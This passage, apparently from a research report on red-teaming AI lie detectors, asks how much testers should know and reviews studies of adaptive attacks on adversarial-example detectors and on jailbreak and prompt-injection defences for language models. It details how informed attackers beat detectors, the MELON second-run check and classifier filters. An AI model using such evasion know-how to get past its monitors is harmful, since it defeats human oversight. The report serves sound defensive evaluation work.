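Hans had learned to respond to a confound. In every earlier test, the audience had known the correct answer. The critics suspected only the trainer and sent him out, but Hans still passed because everyone else in the room knew the answer. Similarly, a probe can pass its builder's confound tests and still depend on something the builder has not thought of.

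Pfungst needed to blind the questioners. He could know everything about the horse, the trial and his own theory, provided he did not give Hans the answer. Red teams that write prompts to test a lie detector are in the questioners' position. If they know which answers are meant to be lies, the wording of their prompts may reveal it, and the probe may respond to the wording. Tests in which the system prompt orders the model to lie are an extreme case, because the cue is explicit.

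Oser adds that Pfungst tried to suppress his own cues and failed, because they were involuntary. This is a reason to withhold the builder's expectations from testers instead of sharing them and asking testers to ignore them. It is only an analogy, though, since Pfungst was trying to control his body and a red team would be trying to control its judgement.

### The visitor who removed the prism

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The rays supposedly made a faint spark or a phosphorescent screen slightly brighter. Many scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect, but others saw nothing. Blondlot's supporters said the others' eyes were not sensitive enough, according to *September 1904*, the American Physical Society's short history of the affair.

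The American physicist Robert Wood, who had failed to detect the rays in his own laboratory, visited Blondlot's in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, *The n-Rays*. He first offered to put his hand in the path of the rays at moments of his choosing, while the experimenter watched the screen and called out the changes. The calls bore no relation to the movements of Wood's hand.

In another demonstration, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, which the observer located by watching a thin luminous line. The room was dark, so Wood could remove the prism without anyone noticing. The observer went on finding the bright points in the same places. Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to use the screen to tell which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials, and blamed fatigue. Wood then secretly replaced a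 steel file, which was supposed to give off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and his colleague went on seeing the effect.

The observers got all three prism trials wrong, which is good evidence that they could not see the spectrum, since someone who could see it should have been right every time. It is much weaker evidence about whether they were guessing, because a guesser would get all three wrong one time in eight.

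In this case the attacker, Wood, was fully informed and the observers were blinded. He knew how the apparatus worked, what he had changed, and what the believers expected. The swap was a good test because they believed that metals gave off the rays and wood did not, so he needed to know their expectations. The N-ray affair therefore supports keeping the correct answer from whoever has to report what they see, not keeping the builder's claim from an attacker.

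Wood admitted that he arrived "in a doubting frame of mind", so when he reports seeing no change in brightness, a believer could fairly reply that he had not expected to see one. The tests with the hand, the prism and the file depend much less on his eyesight, because in those he compared other people's reports with what he had done.

Wood was also suspicious of the photographs that supporters offered as objective proof. The experimenter moved the plate by hand every five seconds between the position with N-rays and the position without them, and knew which was which. He might have held the plate a fraction of a second longer in one position without realising it. Wood proposed that one person choose between two identical-looking screens, only one of which blocked the rays, and record the choice. A second person would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place.

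### Hide the answer, not the apparatus

None of these precautions required hiding how the equipment worked. Oser says the best blind analyses hide only the final answer and let researchers look at anything else. Klein and Roodman likewise recommend hiding as little as possible. KTeV hid slightly too much, and had to reveal the random sign early because it interfered with a full study of the experiment's errors.

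Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, takes the KTeV episode as evidence against blind analysis in general. He thinks blinding makes unexpected errors harder to find and addresses a problem physics may not have. Klein and Roodman concede that nobody has proved the bias. They found that past measurements of four quantities were closer to the averages published beforehand than to the values physicists accept now, but shared flaws in technique could have produced the same pattern. Golub adds that the big shifts came when precision improved sharply, so he suspects new techniques caused them.

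Golub also cites Richter's pion story as a case where blinding was a serious obstacle, but the story as Richter told it involves no blinding. His team missed the decay because a published result had led them to expect a much weaker signal, so the story supports shielding searchers from other people's conclusions.

His complaint about errors is more persuasive, and it limits what a builder should hide. A builder who withheld the training data to keep a red team unbiased would remove the best place to look for confounds. In the defensible version of the position, the builder gives the attacker the weights, the threshold and the labelled answers, but withholds any predictions about what the attacker will find. Experiments on expectation effects are the way to learn how much difference this withholding makes.

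### Does a partisan need blinding?

One objection to hiding the builder's expectations is that blind analysis was designed for scientists who are supposed to be neutral, but a red team's job is to make the detector fail. The team might try harder if the builder claims that nobody can get the detection rate below 90%. On this view, it makes little sense to protect the red team from bias, because the builder hired it to be biased against the detector.

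The reply is that an attacker can want to break a detector without knowing where it is weak. An attacker who believes that topic cannot be a confound will put all that extra effort into testing something else.

Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, describe a sceptic who avoided this trap. They had published evidence that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as König (king), had better careers. Another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, doubted it and asked for the data. Rerunning the original analysis gave the same result, but the connection disappeared when Simonsohn analysed the data in a different way, which Silberzahn and Uhlmann came to regard as better. If he had only checked their arithmetic, he would have confirmed a finding he did not believe. However, he knew the published result from the start and it did not mislead him, so a determined sceptic can sometimes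 do without blinding.

Partisanship also creates bias. MacCoun and Perlmutter include the desire to refute competitors among the motives that distort what people infer from data. A red team that badly wants to win may count all 15 doubtful answers in the earlier example as lies the probe missed, and hiding the builder's expectations would not prevent this. Wood's tests suggest that a better safeguard is to let the partisan design the attack but not judge the outcome. The threshold already determines whether the probe flagged an answer, but deciding whether the answer was a lie takes judgement. Someone who does not know whether the probe flagged it can decide more fairly than the attacker or the builder.

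## The case for limiting the attacker to what a real adversary would know

The third position is that a test should give the attacker only what an adversary in deployment could have, because a test with unlimited access can lead a developer to reject a useful detector. In the earlier example, a red team with the probe's weights and training data got 60% of lies past it, while a team that knew nothing about the probe got 2% past. Supporters of full disclosure would judge the probe by the 60% figure, but the people who try to evade it in deployment may never see its weights, and it might work well against them.

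The main statement of this position is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton. They assume that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attack requires. Before building a countermeasure, a designer should estimate how likely the attack is, given the resources it would take and what the attacker would gain. The designer then simulates the attack to measure the damage, and decides whether the risk justifies the expense of the countermeasure.

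For the probe, the calculation might look like this. If attackers of type $k$ make $n_k$ attempts a year, succeed at a rate $R_k$ and do damage $D_k$ with each success, the expected damage is

$$\sum_k n_k R_k D_k.$$

Suppose outsiders who know nothing about the probe make 1,000 attempts to get a lie past it and succeed 2% of the time, while an insider with the weights makes one attempt with a 60% chance of success. On average, the outsiders get 20 lies through and the insider gets 0.6. If every missed lie does the same damage, the insider accounts for only 3% of the expected damage, and a builder who spends most of the budget on stopping insiders is wasting that money. If the insider's lie does 100 times as much damage, the insider accounts for three quarters. The case for limiting the attacker's knowledge is therefore much stronger for a spam filter than for a monitor that has to catch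 a rare but catastrophic act.

Overestimating the attacker also has a drawback. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) reports that automated defenders overreact to false alarms if they are trained on the assumption that attackers know more than they do. The probe's builder could make the same mistake by lowering the threshold until even the informed red team struggles to evade detection. If this raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, the 100,000 answers in the earlier example would produce 4,995 false alarms instead of 999.

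### What real attackers seem to do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that real attackers use the gradient-based methods common in research. They searched a database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures for two relevant terms and found two results for one and six for the other. They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal from visitors. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers reviewed about half of them, stopping when they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. Those pages relied on simple visual changes, including kinds that phishers have used for decades, and the researchers thought it unlikely that the attackers had calculated gradients to make them.

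They admit that they cannot be certain. Their sample also includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the analysts would not have seen a page if a more sophisticated attack had caused the detector to classify it as harmless with high confidence.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* similarly argues that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, and that designers do not build these detectors for outsiders to query.

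However, an attacker without gradients can still be dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that real attackers could use trial and error instead. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers 77 papers on threats to AI agents that state what access the attacker has. About 52% assume that the attacker can only send queries, and another 27% assume no access to the model at all. The survey attributes these choices partly to convenience, but it also treats the success of such attacks as evidence that people can compromise agents without inside knowledge. A builder who insists on a realistic test may therefore still get a bad result.

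### What secrecy can buy

Secrecy helps a defender partly by making it harder for attackers to learn from failure. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first three look for automated behaviour, illegitimate access and unusual activity, and only the last examines the content. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and may get different responses to the same post. A red team with a private copy of the lie detector gets an exact score for every answer, so it would learn much more from each attempt than a user who never finds out that a monitor exists.

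Secrecy also slows attackers down, though perhaps not by much. In a 2021 contest, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors and could see only the probability that each detector assigned to a page. Four teams got every page past every detector. One person working alone had finished by the twelfth day, after 608 queries.

The contest's winners needed only 320 queries, but they were a team of two and submitted their final entry on the last of the 42 days. Another team used 9,982 queries, but it had automated them, so they probably took little human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries alone is a poor way to measure the effort behind an attack. Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure, since the winners had waited to see how others did.

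Attackers also risk exposure while they probe a system. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, say that research on machine-learning security usually ignores this risk. They attacked a classifier on 100 images, after training it partly on attack images. Every attack succeeded, after an average of about 21 queries with white-box access and 72 with black-box access. They then added a monitor that raised an alarm when recent queries looked suspiciously similar. With the monitor, the white-box attacker succeeded on 7 images before being caught and the black-box attacker on 13.

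When the researchers let the attacker adapt to the monitor, the attacker eventually succeeded almost 100% of the time. But it had to send more queries and correctly guess one of the monitor's settings, and a bad guess could trigger the alarm. A defender can easily change this setting after a leak, so it is close to the kind of secret that supporters of full disclosure accept.

The monitor is useful only if attackers have to practise on the live system. The white-box attacker in this experiment sent its queries to the monitored model, but a real attacker with the model's weights could practise on a private copy without anyone noticing.

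Eykholt and colleagues discuss a published attack that assumed a generous threat model. The attack was on a hospital system that flags staff who open patient records without good reason, and the attacker was a doctor or nurse who knew the detector's internals and all or part of the hospital's access log. With the whole log, the attack hid the access to the target record 77% of the time and the accesses that served as cover 100% of the time. With part of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%.

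Even the partial log covered about 24,700 accesses a week, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would observe about 140. The estimate is rough because it counts patients seen and omits what the doctor learns from colleagues. But the attack would probably still need help from the IT department, and someone there could bypass the detector altogether. Similarly, an insider who can copy the lie detector's weights may also be able to switch it off. If so, making the probe resistant to an attacker with the weights would not help much against that insider, though it would still help against an outsider who obtained a leaked copy.

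### How secrets get out

Attackers can obtain a system's design without working at the company that built it. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a badly configured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Anyone who found them could have downloaded information about its models. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its detector's scores to the emails it scanned. Outside researchers collected enough of these scores to train a substitute model, which they used to prepare attacks on the real one. Staff at Kaspersky, another security company, showed that an attacker could do the same to their own malware detector using only its verdicts of malicious or harmless.

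A builder who wants to test the lie detector realistically would have to decide which of several adversaries to imitate.

| Adversary | What it could know | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A user who never sees the flags | Perhaps only that a monitor exists | Rumour or a public statement |
| A customer who sees every flag | Enough to train a substitute probe | Repeated queries |
| Someone with stolen files | The weights, the threshold and the labelled answers | A leak |
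| A later AI model | The type of probe and how the builder trained it | A published paper in the model's training data |

An adversary could move down this table while the probe is in use. A red team that imitates an ignorant user may measure the probe's performance accurately this month, but one leak would make the result obsolete. Schwinn and colleagues warn that if a system relies on obscurity, its entire robustness is at risk once someone uncovers the secret. After a leak, the builder would want to know how the probe performs against someone who has the weights, so it would be better to run that test beforehand.

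A separate worry is that secrecy deters honest researchers more than criminals. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*, model this as a game in which hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell it and usually gain more by doing so. If $w(s_i)$ is a weight that rises with hacker $i$'s skill, the chance that this hacker finds a flaw first is

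$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)},$$

where the sum covers everyone searching that system. Closed systems cost more to examine than open ones.

Suppose an honest and a malicious hacker are equally skilled, so each has an even chance of being first if both search. The flaw is worth 2 units to the honest hacker and 10 to the malicious one, and examining the closed system is worthwhile only if the expected gain is more than 3. The honest hacker would expect to gain 1, so doesn't search. The malicious hacker would expect to gain at least 5, so searches and finds the flaw first. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

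The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and Park and Park say it does not immediately extend to cases where everyone faces some cost. It also compares systems open to everybody with systems closed to everybody. If a builder keeps a detector closed to the public but pays a red team to examine it, the payment removes the cost that keeps honest searchers out.

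*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system may make attacks harder, but objects to using secrecy as the main protection rather than as one measure among many.

### Where the two sides disagree

Athalye and colleagues also ask for realistic threat models, but they would still tell the attacker the model's architecture and training algorithm. Schwinn and colleagues favour white-box tests but also want threat models to account for an attacker's effort. Testers can let the attacker know a lot about a detector without assuming unlimited time to attack it.

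Apruzzese and colleagues also say it is appropriate for white-box research to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but that companies have limited budgets and can reasonably prioritise more common threats. They object when reviewers reject a defence simply because its threat model assumes a less knowledgeable attacker.

One of their own reviewers distinguished between a defence that resists attackers who can only send queries and one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. The reviewer thought it was reasonable to claim the first but not the second. Suppose users of the lie detector can write prompts but cannot see its scores. The builder could reasonably claim that the detector resists these users even if they have read a full description of how it works. The detector would be much less reassuring if it stopped working once users learned that it reads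 the model's internal states.

In their reply, Apruzzese and colleagues said they would welcome defences that withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge, but that a defence against a likely threat is useful even if it would fail against a better-informed attacker. This is true, but the builder needs to say which kind of defence it has, and it cannot determine that from a test with an uninformed attacker.

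Testers still need to look at the best attack when they restrict the attacker's knowledge. In a 2020 contest, attackers could only submit malware to a set of detectors and see the scores. The winning detector stopped 77% of what they submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector. The 77% is a fair estimate of how the detector will perform if most real attackers resemble the average contestant, but not if the best contestant shares the method with everyone else.

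A tester can measure results at several levels of attacker knowledge instead of choosing one. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a series of attackers who have the same goal and can make the same kinds of changes to a file, but whose knowledge ranges from no access to the system's internals to an understanding of how its first layers work. The authors consider an attacker with perfect knowledge potentially unrealistic but informative about the worst case. Testing the lie detector this way would give the builder both the 2% and the 60%, and the gap between them would show how much the probe's performance depends on secrecy.

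Reports of such results have to define the attacker's levels of knowledge precisely. Apruzzese and colleagues found that some papers use "white-box" for an attacker who has the training data, and others use it for one who doesn't. Another paper calls the second kind "gray-box". They recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. This matters for monitors with several parts, because an attacker who has every weight of a probe may know nothing about a filter that runs before it.

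### The argument over black-box audits

The same dispute arises when outsiders audit AI systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so these auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also cannot examine components separately. The same limitation frustrates spammers facing Facebook's layered defenses, but an auditor is supposed to find out which part of a system works.

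Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access as well, which would let them use gradients, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it (train it further) to look for hidden abilities. They also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, their term for information such as the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. For the lie detector, white-box access would let an auditor examine the weights, but the auditor would need outside-the-box access to see the labelled answers, where confounds are easiest to spot.

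*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and says that the results faithfully reflect how a system behaves in practice. It also says that black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger access. But it does not settle when auditors need more access, so it does not really contradict Casper and colleagues.

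Developers have several reasons for withholding details. Hall and colleagues list trade secrets, data privacy, system security, national security and public safety among the objections to transparency. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. As of January 2024, they knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading AI system that had given auditors more than black-box access and limited documentation, such as the summaries known as model cards.

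The security concern has some basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but also carries the greatest security risk, because evaluators who see a model's activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. The paper recommends technical, legal and physical safeguards. For example, evaluators could work at the developer's offices or run their tests through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

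With such an arrangement, the need for secrecy is a reason to control how a red team works, but only a weak reason to give it less information. The arrangement doesn't affect the argument about likely attackers, which concerns the success rate the builder should use to decide whether to deploy the probe.

### What this position leaves out

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker by its goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and by knowledge they mean what it knows about the system's components. Their position leaves open whether a red team should be told that the builder has ruled out a topic confound or expects a detection rate above 90%. Copying a real adversary wouldn't settle this either, since only some adversaries will have read the builder's claims.

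The 2021 phishing contest suggests that information about results can affect an attack even when it reveals nothing new about the detectors. A public leaderboard showed how many queries each team had used. The winners said they had considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their plan when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the timing does not fit. The rules also rewarded using fewer queries, so responding to the leader's score was sensible.

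The developer's expectations could still bias auditors, whether they have black-box access or more. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the developer's internal test results. This would help auditors avoid repeating tests, but would also tell them what the developer found and where it looked. A red team with only black-box access might never see those results. But it would have to guess more about where to search, so a confident remark from the developer could influence it more than it would influence a team that could check the training data.

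## What knowledge of the detector adds to an attack

Supporters of full disclosure expect an attacker who knows how a detector works to do much better than one who doesn't. People who rely on secrecy expect the same, because otherwise hiding the design would protect nothing. Measuring the advantage requires attacking the same detector with and without the knowledge, while keeping the attacker's skill, effort and feedback the same. Almost no studies have done all of this, but several come close enough to give a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps and what else an attacker needs.

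### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven papers published the previous year. Some detectors were second neural networks trained to recognise altered images. Others looked for statistical oddities, or blurred the image or added randomness to see whether the classifier changed its answer. Seven of the detectors had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They used MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object.

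Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their builders had reported, even against an attacker who didn't know they were there. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple images like the digits.

One detector proposed by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues did well in the first of these tests. They made altered images that fooled an ordinary digit classifier, then trained a new classifier on the original digits plus an eleventh class containing all the altered images. The system treats any image that the new classifier puts in the eleventh class as an attack.

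Carlini and Wagner attacked this detector at all three levels of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker made images to fool the ordinary classifier, and the perfect-knowledge attacker attacked the new one directly. For the limited-knowledge attacker, they trained the defender's classifier on half of the training images and gave the attacker the other half. The attacker trained a substitute in the same way, made images that fooled it, and tried them on the defender's classifier.

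| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded on MNIST | Average change to the image | Average change with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Under 1% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Limited knowledge | 98% | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The detector caught 98.5% of the attacks from the attacker who was unaware of it, and the classifier correctly labelled about half of the rest. The detector caught almost none of the attacks from the attacker with limited knowledge and none from the one with perfect knowledge.

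The other two columns give the distance between the altered image and the original, treating each as a list of pixel values. The limited-knowledge attacker had to change the images more than twice as much as the one with perfect knowledge. Almost all of that extra change came from not having the classifier's parameters, since the same attacker would have needed a distance of 5.1 with no detector, and the detector added only 4% to that.

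The extra change may still matter in practice, because elsewhere in the study people could begin to notice the alterations at a distance of 3.81. A rule against visible changes might therefore have stopped many of the limited-knowledge attacks. A success rate is easier to interpret if the tester also reports what the attacker had to give up to achieve it.

Learning the type of defence and the training method raised the attacker's success rate against this detector from under 1% to 98%, and learning the exact parameters added only two points. Knowing the exact training data mattered little against another of the ten detectors, which compared the classifier's internal representation of an image with its representations of training images. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, did as well as one with the defender's own data.

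If lie-detecting probes behave the same way, a published description of the probe gives an attacker most of what they need, even if the builder keeps the weights secret. However, the limited-knowledge attacker of 2017 had a description and could also train a working copy of the detector to practise on.

### How the attack came to include the detector

An attack on an image classifier searches for an image that scores well on some objective. The usual objective rewards a candidate for staying close to the original image and for making the classifier rank the wrong label above the correct one. A zero-knowledge attacker's objective doesn't include the detector, so it doesn't steer the search away from whatever the detector responds to.

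Against the eleventh-class detector, the informed attacker only needed to know which network to target and barely had to change anything else. "Attack" is just another label in the new classifier, so a search that raises the score for the digit 3 above the scores for all other labels also raises it above the score for "attack".

Detectors separate from the classifier took more work to attack. For one, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single function that kept the classifier's ten scores and added an eleventh, which was the highest exactly when the detector flagged the image. The same attack, run on this combined function, fooled the classifier and the detector together every time, at an average distance of 2.31. For the detector that compared internal representations, they added a penalty to the objective. The penalty was zero while the image looked more typical than half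 of the training images, and it grew as the image became less typical than that.

Knowing about the hypothetical probe helps an attacker because they can then specify the goal as a lie that scores below $t$, whereas an unaware attacker's goal is just a lie.

A stronger search can also make a detector less effective even when the attacker knows nothing about it. Another of the ten detectors, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from two older, simpler attacks. When the researchers used a better attack that still ignored the detector, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. A builder who saw both results might wrongly conclude that the second attacker knew about the detector.

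### The blank margins

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. Altered images contained much more of the last patterns, which hardly vary among ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the detector caught attacks that were not designed to evade it.

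They then asked why the detector worked. Each MNIST digit is centred in a slightly larger frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always blank. The last 74 of the 784 patterns mostly describe those edge pixels, and together they account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images. A typical attack leaves faint marks on the edge as well as on the digit, and the detector was responding to the marks on the edge.

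On CIFAR-10, the researchers found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary images. The difference on MNIST came from how the dataset's makers framed the digits and is not a general property of adversarial examples. It was what this report calls a confound, and it undermined both claims a builder might make, because the detector did not respond to adversarial alteration as such and an attacker who knew about the margins could leave them unchanged. The researchers then beat the detector with images that changed only the earlier patterns.

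The detection rate on MNIST did not reveal the problem. A test on CIFAR-10 would have shown that the detector failed there, but not why. To find the cause, someone had to know which patterns the detector relied on and look at where those patterns lay in the training images. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts might have found the blank margins by chance, but would have had far less information to work with. This is the best evidence in the study that knowing how the detector works helps in testing the validity claim as well as the robustness claim.

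The attackers also had to question the obvious explanation, that altered images contain more of the unusual patterns. Carlini and Wagner advise that when large abnormalities appear in the data, "one must be careful to understand their cause".

### An informed attack that failed

Perfect knowledge was not enough to beat a detector designed by Reuben Feinman and colleagues. The detector runs the classifier on the same image many times, switching off different randomly chosen parts of the network each time (a technique called dropout), and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it.

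Carlini and Wagner first tried the method that had worked before, combining the classifier and the detector into one function. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the detector's builders could have reported that it caught most attacks from someone who knew everything about it.

The researchers found that their objective was at fault. The detector's measure of variation was on a scale that the search could not balance against the other terms, so the search usually stalled. They switched to the simpler objective of fooling a set of fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. An image that fools all of them will probably get consistent answers from new random copies too. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

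The attacker knew the same things on both attempts, but a better objective raised the success rate from roughly 40% at best to 98%. So a low success rate from a fully informed red team could mean either that the detector is strong or that the team posed the problem badly.

The dropout detector impressed Carlini and Wagner most, and was the only one of the ten that they thought they had not completely broken. The successful attack needed an average change of 3.68 on MNIST, against 2.05 with no detector. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual change, although people still couldn't see the difference. Images made to fool one trained model fooled another 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more change, so an attacker gained fairly little from having the parameters. Carlini and Wagner count this in the detector's favour, because an attack with perfect knowledge was nearly as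 hard as one without the parameters.

This suggests another use for tests at several levels of attacker knowledge. A small gap in success between informed and uninformed attackers is good news if both find the detector hard to beat, because a leak would then do the builder less harm.

### Thirteen builders who had attacked their own defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose builders tested them with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and got past all of them. They reported every result, and the builders of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the findings.

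The builders had claimed that their defences would hold against an attacker who had the weights. The builders themselves had the weights, the code, the training data and months of experience with the design, so ignorance of how the defences worked cannot explain why their own attacks were so much weaker. The table shows the accuracy of four of the defences under attack.

| Defence | Main problem with the builders' attack | Accuracy, builders' attack | Accuracy, new attack |
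|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with training on attack images | Relied on gradients that the defence deliberately made useless | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | Did not average over the defence's randomness at each step | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | Averaged several failed attacks instead of improving one | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Spent effort on fooling detectors that did not affect the outcome | 30% | 11% |

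Three explanations seem possible: poor methods, too little effort, and the builders' hope that their defence would survive.

The evidence for poor methods is the strongest. Tramèr and colleagues traced each failure to specific choices, such as reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or choosing an objective that could improve without bringing the attacker closer to success. Their own attacks were consistently simpler than the builders' and used only well-known tools. They suspect that earlier papers were partly to blame, because those papers presented the final successful attack without explaining how it was found, so builders could copy it but had no example of how to design a new one.

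Effort mattered too, though it wasn't always enough. k-Winners Take All had tested its defence with attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps, and it still did not make reliable progress. The defence had the obscured gradients described earlier, this time by design. The team succeeded by estimating the general direction from 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, and then needed only 100 steps. This took a lot of computing, but the team also had to know where to use it.

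The third explanation is harder to assess. In two cases the builders' own results contained a warning. The Mixup defence kept an accuracy of 63.4% against an attack that ignored it and about 57% against one designed to beat it. An informed attack should normally do much better than an unaware one, so Tramèr and colleagues call the similarity a red flag. With the defence, the classifier scored 43.9% under the new attack, almost the same as the 42.5% it scored without the defence. The builders of another detector reported that one version of their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and a close variant over 32%, when the two usually differ by a few points at most. The cause was an unusual feature of their attack code, which they later said was intentional.

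A builder who badly wanted a different result might have investigated either oddity, but one with no stake in the outcome and little experience of attacks could also have missed them. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the builders of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training "seemed to have done everything right". They had designed a sensible attack for their own defence, but it was the wrong one.

A comparison of two automated tools shows that the attack method alone can produce large gaps in results, regardless of what a tester hopes to find. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues ran both tools against 24 defences. The first, AutoAttack, runs the same four attacks on every defence. The second searches for a combination of attacks, objectives and changes to the network that suits each defence. The second tool found between 3.0% and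 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of the defences, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

The second tool also had less than perfect knowledge, since it could examine the working model but not the training data or the training algorithm. Wishful thinking isn't needed to explain gaps of that size, though it may still have influenced the thirteen builders. Finding out whether it made things worse would require comparing attackers who used the same methods but hoped for different results.

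### Twelve defences for language models

Yao and colleagues thought in 2021 that inventing truly new attacks was beyond fully automated methods. Attackers can now use language models for a different kind of automation, in which the model writes an attempt, reads the response and revises. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues used this approach, along with reinforcement learning, gradient methods and human contestants, to attack twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a chatbot break its own rules, and others were meant to stop prompt injection. Most of the builders had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

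Four of the twelve are filters, separate classifiers that read text and flag attacks, so they are the closest to an AI monitor. The model behind each filter was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker was a language model that received the filter's score and verdict after each attempt and had up to 800 attempts per case. The table compares this attacker with a fixed attack from a public test set.

| Filter | Success rate, fixed attack | Success rate, adaptive attack | Median attempts before first success |
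|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out cases in which the attacker never succeeded. PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% without a filter to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small gains if they were tuned to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

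Static tests can be misleading. When the researchers tested GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score on the static test with that model.

#### A defence that depended on a secret

MELON, one of the twelve, gives the most direct measure of how much knowing the detector helped an attacker. It runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the instructions probably came from the material it was reading, and MELON flags an attack. The method relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

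With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time when it knew everything in MELON's paper and code. So feedback and repeated attempts added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19.

MELON stopped 24% of the adaptive attacks before the attacker was told about the defence and 5% afterwards, so disclosure removed about four-fifths of the remaining protection. The attacker mostly succeeded even without being told anything, but the lost protection matters more to someone who relies on the defence. The exact numbers are uncertain because Nasr and colleagues ran a single search on each case and say that results vary a good deal between runs.

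#### Five hundred people who had not been told

The same team ran a public contest with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell entrants that there might be defences. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, then try again.

In every scenario, at least one entrant succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest. Three entrants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Comparing the search with the entrants as a group favors the entrants, because hundreds of people may have tried a given scenario, while the search had one run at it.

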